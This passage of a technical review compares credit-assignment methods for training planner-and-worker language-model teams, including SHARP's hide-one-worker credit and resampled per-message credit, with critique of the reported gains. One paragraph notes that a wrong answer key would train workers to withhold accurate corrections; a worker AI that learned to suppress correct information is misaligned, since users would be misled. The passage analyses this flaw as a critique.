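For the same reason, the rise in helpful reports isn't independent evidence of success, because the method trained for those labels. Final accuracy is a better test. Report-based credit scored 2.5 points higher than shared credit, but only 1.0 point higher than imitation alone. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two independent scores near 72% is about 1.8 points. The actual standard error should be smaller because both systems answered the same questions, but Wu and colleagues report no range over repeated training runs. The 39% fall in critical steps relative to imitation is more striking, particularly since the reward didn't penalize resource use.

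Most of the improvement came from imitation, before reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the model's score with subagents from 58.0% to 72.5%, and report-based training then raised it to 73.5%. The original model scored slightly higher without subagents, at 59.0%, but the fully trained model scored 7 points lower without them, at 66.5%. For a team that can't yet delegate usefully, good demonstrations are probably a better place to start than a more elaborate way to assign credit.

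In both studies, the best team's subagents were trained with a signal based partly on a judgement of their own work, even though the studies' results on freezing seem to disagree. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that unfreezing subagents and broadcasting the team reward to them is not enough.

### SHARP: hide one worker's answer

The trainer doesn't need a judge if it can measure how the team does without a worker's output. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, hides one worker's output, has the planner answer again, and subtracts the new score from the original. In one example, a worker looked up a population figure and the team correctly answered 92%. Without the worker's output, the planner incorrectly guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1.

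Each worker's reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times this credit, plus up to 0.1 for valid use of tools. Leaving out the tool reward, there are four possibilities:

| With the worker | Without the worker | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.8 |
| Right | Right | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.9 |

The planner gets extra credit based on the average of its workers' positive credits. It gets no extra penalty when a worker does harm, so training discourages harmful assignments less than it encourages useful ones.

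The credit is reliable only if the answer key is correct. In another example, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team gave that answer. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which evidently matched the key, so *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents the worker as harmful. Training on such cases would teach workers to withhold accurate corrections.

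When agents take turns, hiding a worker's message to measure its contribution can give the worker too little credit. If the worker finds a name and the planner repeats it in the next instruction, the name stays in the conversation even after the worker's message is hidden. The trainer should therefore discard everything written after the hidden message and generate it again, although this takes more compute. According to Zhang's survey, such comparisons measure an action's real effect only if the trainer restores the whole earlier situation, including web pages and tools, so re-entering the earlier text isn't always enough.

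With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks. That is 1.75 points higher than MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker method with a shared reward, which averaged 30.81. A single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.89. SHARP's reported 14% gain over multi-agent methods is relative to the average of four alternatives, one of them untrained.

On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several lookups, accuracy was 47.00% without the extra credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only and 50.76% with credit for both. The test set had 200 questions, so the two smaller gains amount to one or two questions and the largest to seven or eight. Measuring credit also raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. A fairer test would let the shared-reward team use the same extra time for more attempts.

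After training, 13.0% of subagent calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. Removing any one of the other calls did not change whether the team was right. Many of those calls may have been unnecessary, but some were probably backups for each other.

### Find the message that broke the attempt

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes that Shapley-style methods don't directly address how to use their credit in the later training of language models. Training needs a signal for each message, and an agent may write several. For failed attempts, one option is to find the first error, penalise that message and spare the earlier ones. This avoids penalising a planner when the solver makes a mistake in carrying out a sound plan.

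Errors after the first can also matter. For example, a solver might make an arithmetic slip and a checker might then approve the result. Resampling the rest of the attempt after each message gives the team's chance of success at that point.

| Point in the attempt | Team's chance of success | Credit for the latest message |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | |
| After the planner's sound plan | 65% | +5 points |
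| After the solver's slip | 20% | −45 points |
| After the checker approves it | 0% | −20 points |

First-error credit would penalise only the solver, even though the team still had a 20% chance of success after the solver's error and lost it when the checker missed that error. A checker that never shares the blame for a missed error gets no signal from the cases it is meant to catch. The last column gives every agent a signal, and its entries add up to the final result minus the chance of success at the start.

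These estimates take a lot of compute. With 25 continuations per estimate, an estimate of 20% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and a discussion with 16 messages would need up to 400 continuations. If a single message probably caused the failure, the trainer can start in the middle, check whether the chance of success has already fallen, and repeat the test within the half where it fell. Four such tests, or 100 continuations, would usually find the message.

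Even that is too much to do for every training attempt, but the trainer can do it for a sample of failures to check a signal that takes less compute, such as a judge's labels or an influence bonus.
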